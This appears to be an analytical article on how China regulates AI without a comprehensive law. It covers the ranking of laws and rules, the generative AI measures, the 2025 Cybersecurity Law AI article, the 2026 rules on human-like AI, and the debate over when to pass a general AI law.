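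CSET's introduction carries no correction. Werner added an update in November 2025 but left the headline and the "preliminary review project" line unchanged. The update presents the October 2025 amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, which added a provision on AI, as a strategic shift away from a standalone AI law. The NPCSC's March 2025 work report, which Wei excerpted, gives some reason to doubt this. It listed the Cybersecurity Law among the bills for that year and separately promised more research on AI legislation, so the NPCSC was already planning to do both before the supposed shift. The NPCSC also kept AI in its 2026 plan. Werner could still be right that the government had come to prefer amending existing laws, which would fit the State Council's decision to stop naming an AI law in 2025.

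## Which rules govern AI in China without a comprehensive law?

AI companies in China must already follow rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and, since July 2026, AI companions. Ministries and agencies issued nearly all of these rules under broader laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. This limits what the rules can require and how severely regulators can punish violations.

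### What each level of legislation can do

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks national laws above State Council regulations, and both above ministries' departmental rules. Only a law can define a crime, restrict personal freedom, or set the basic rules of civil law, taxation and litigation. The legislature can let the State Council regulate some of these subjects before passing a law on them, normally for up to five years, but not crimes or detention.

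Departmental rules must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without one of these as a basis, a ministry can't add to people's obligations, reduce their rights or give itself new powers. When a subject falls under several ministries, they must either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. This is probably why several agencies often issue AI rules jointly.

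Most of the limits on the penalties available at each level are in the Administrative Penalty Law. The Legislation Law does not list those penalties.

| | National law | State Council regulation | Departmental rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The NPC or the NPCSC | The State Council | Ministries and agencies |
| What it can punish with | Any penalty, including prison | Administrative penalties such as fines and loss of a license, but not detention | Warnings, public criticism and limited fines, unless a law or regulation provides for more |
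| Who can annul it | The NPC, if the NPCSC passed it | The NPCSC | The State Council |
| Example that covers AI | Cybersecurity Law | Regulations on network data security | Interim Measures on generative AI |

A ministry can therefore order chatbot companies to label their output or assess its risks if the order has a higher-level legal basis. It probably couldn't let them train on copyrighted works for free, or change who must prove fault when AI harms someone. Those questions most likely belong to the "basic civil system," which the Legislation Law reserves for laws, so settling them would take a new law or an amendment to an existing one.

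### How the generative AI measures work

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are the best-known departmental rules on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 1 lists four statutes as their basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.

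The rules' strictest provisions are about content. According to MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024), the main bans cover content that could subvert state power, overthrow socialism or endanger national security. Preventing discrimination and protecting personal data come second. The bans have a clear statutory basis because the Cybersecurity Law already forbade using networks for such purposes.

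The filing system has a weaker legal basis. Providers of consumer chatbots file details of their algorithms with the national internet regulator and of their models with local regulators. Officials ask about training data, computing resources and security assessments before they approve a service, so MLex calls the system "effectively a vetting process." None of the four statutes expressly requires a company to file an algorithm or a model, so the agencies have to rely on more general provisions about security.

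Most of the penalties also come from the statutes. For example, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of annual revenue for a provider that mishandles users' personal information. But some duties, such as telling the public whom a service is meant for, exist only in the Measures. If no law or State Council regulation covers a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

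The Measures set no fine of their own. The April 2023 draft included a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000, but the agencies removed it along with several of the harder obligations. The fine was small, and a suspension would usually be a greater threat to a chatbot company.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The NPCSC added AI to the Cybersecurity Law on October 28, 2025, in an amendment that took effect on January 1, 2026. According to NPC Observer's record of the bill, the Party's cyberspace office held public consultations in 2022 and 2025 before the NPCSC reviewed the bill in September and October 2025. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports that the draft had no AI content at the first review. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that some NPCSC members, local governments and members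 of the public then asked for AI to be included.

The resulting Article 20 directs the state to support basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, build infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. In CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), the legislature's spokesman, Wang Xiang, called it a "provision of principle" (原则性规定). It sets no specific requirements for companies and carries no penalty.

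Still, The Legal 500 describes the article as a legislative basis for later AI rules. That could help with the problem of the filing system, since an agency can now cite a law that mentions AI supervision by name. It is less clear whether such a general sentence is enough to justify a new burden on companies.

Other parts of the amendment may affect AI companies more. *Regulating AI and strengthening legal liability* (2025), from the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, notes that the amendment increases legal liability and extends the Cybersecurity Law's reach outside China. Because the generative AI measures use that law's penalties, its stricter penalties can also apply to chatbot providers.

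Wei (2025) discussed the article only briefly in *October 2025*, an issue mostly about neighborhood committees. He called it "the first statutory provision on AI governance" and said the amendments had already produced plenty of commentary. He linked to an analysis by China Briefing and to his own comparison of the old and new texts, but did not say whether the article binds companies or what it means for a comprehensive AI law.

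### New rules in 2026

Agencies kept issuing rules in 2026, including some on risks that earlier rules had mostly not covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that on March 20 several regulators jointly issued measures on AI ethics reviews. Organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks have to set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, applied to universities as well as companies and let them outsource the reviews. Reviewers were to check for threats to human life and to the Party-led social order.

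The CAC and four other agencies adopted measures on "anthropomorphic" AI on April 10, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. The measures took effect on July 15. Before launching a human-like service, a provider must complete a safety assessment and report it to the provincial internet regulator. The provider must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

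IAPP's *China's new AI rules* connects these measures to worries about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially among minors and older adults. The Carnegie Endowment's commentary on the draft (2026) called this a significant expansion beyond China's early focus on internet content. The draft covered products that imitate human thinking and communication and interact with users emotionally. Carnegie pointed out that this description could fit only AI companions or almost every chatbot, and that compliance costs would differ greatly between the two.

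On April 3, the CAC also published draft rules on digital avatars for comment. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, they would require clear labels wherever avatars appear and protect people's likeness and reputation when companies create avatars. The rules are not binding until the agency issues a final version.

### Has anyone reviewed the AI rules?

China has a process called "recording and review" (备案审查) for finding legislation that conflicts with higher-ranking legislation or the constitution. The body that issues a regulation or rule must file it within 30 days with another body, which can review it. Verfassungsblog's *Toward a More Rigorous Mechanism for Resolving Legislative Conflicts* (2024) explains that the reviewer is a legislative or administrative body, not a court.

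The NPCSC's part in this process is one of Wei's main subjects. According to his account of the 2025 report, citizens and organizations submitted a record 6,705 requests for review, and the Legislative Affairs Commission disclosed 11 cases in which legislation failed review. In one of the four cases Wei describes, Shanghai had refused permanent local registration to people with a criminal record. The Commission found this inconsistent with equality before the law, and the city repealed the requirement.

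None of the four cases involves AI, and Wei does not describe the other seven. The NPCSC's reports are the wrong place to look for most AI rules anyway. In NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024), Wei explains that ministries file departmental rules with the State Council, where the Ministry of Justice reviews them. The NPCSC oversees these rules only indirectly and cannot annul them.

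Since November 2024, the justice ministry has apparently had to review every newly filed rule, generally within two months. If it followed this procedure, it should have reviewed the 2026 measures on human-like AI by now. That is an inference from the general rules, because the ministry does not have to publish its annual reports. There is no public record of either body rejecting an AI rule.

In a third case Wei describes, Chongqing had required rail operators to follow the city's standards for signs, although local standards are supposed to be voluntary. Wei thought a city could make a particular version of a standard binding, but that adopting all present and future standards let city agencies make law. AI regulators could later face the same objection if they required companies to follow whatever voluntary standards were in force at any given time.

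### Did China replace one law with piecemeal rules?

China had piecemeal AI rules before it planned a single AI law, although Werner saw the Cybersecurity Law amendment as a shift away from one. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on deepfakes in January 2023, months before the State Council first put an AI law on its legislative agenda. China kept adding narrower rules while the science ministry worked on its draft.

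The Cybersecurity Law amendment is also unlikely to have been meant as a substitute for an AI law. Officials had been consulting on the amendment since 2022, but the AI article appeared only at the second review. If the leadership had chosen the amendment to replace an AI law, the first draft would probably have mentioned AI.

Legislative officials were also arguing for a gradual approach while the AI law was still in the State Council's plan. Geopolitechs (2024) summarized a speech that July by Wang Hongyu, who heads the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission. Wang wanted officials to start by interpreting existing law, for instance on whether companies can train models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could make rules for particular uses, as they had for connected vehicles. Wang proposed short, targeted laws or amendments for urgent problems, and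 a general AI law for the issues that all these fields share.

Wang's main reason was economic competition. He said that too much concern for safety could hold back technology and that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each self-propelled vehicle and which critics blame for slowing the British car industry. MLex added that officials saw a need for more consensus. Chinese companies made a similar case, citing American restrictions on advanced chips and arguing that existing laws were enough.

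In 2025, Zhou Guangquan, a vice chair of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum that the legislature saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law. He was also reluctant to borrow the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Zhou spoke only weeks before the State Council dropped the named law. Wang returned to the subject in a journal article, which MLex covered in *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (April 2026). MLex found new priorities in the article but also continuity with his earlier speech.

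The promises of a broader law became stronger after that. The State Council used new language in May, and in July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, talked of speeding up the legislative process for an "AI law," according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On November 3, another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster "foundational, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法). Caixin reported that Wang also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

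The word "foundational" makes a single overarching law a somewhat more likely reading, although 立法 ("legislation") doesn't specify the number or rank of the texts. In November, a senior prosecutor also said prosecutors would help advance "the AI law", according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). None of these officials gave a date, but they clearly weren't treating narrower rules as a replacement for a general law.

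### Should the law come sooner?

Chinese experts disagree on when to legislate. Zhou Hui, who led the CASS Model Law, argued for a legal framework in January 2026, in Cao's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026). Lü Hongbing, a lawyer and member of China's top political advisory body, had called for faster legislation on generative AI the year before, according to Global Times' *It’s imperative to ramp up generative AI legislation to support tech innovation* (2025). Lü's proposal could mean a narrower law than the one Zhou's team drafted.

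Other scholars prefer to wait. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) argues that a new technology's wider effects may take about ten years to become visible. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that calls for early, strict, across-the-board regulation treat very different kinds of AI as the same.

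Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University take a position between the two. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they support specific rules first and a comprehensive law when conditions allow. They also want to move the rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level legislation when appropriate, to give them more authority. This is a good argument for a statute even if one favors gradualism, because agencies have had several years to test these rules and a law could give the filing system the explicit basis it lacks.

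Wei does not appear to have written about the supposed shift to piecemeal rules or taken a side on the timing. The closest parallel in his work is a report in his February 2026 newsletter that regulators responding to a proposed law on the low-altitude economy preferred to begin with lower-level rules. Officials have given similar reasons for going slowly on AI, but Wei did not make the comparison.
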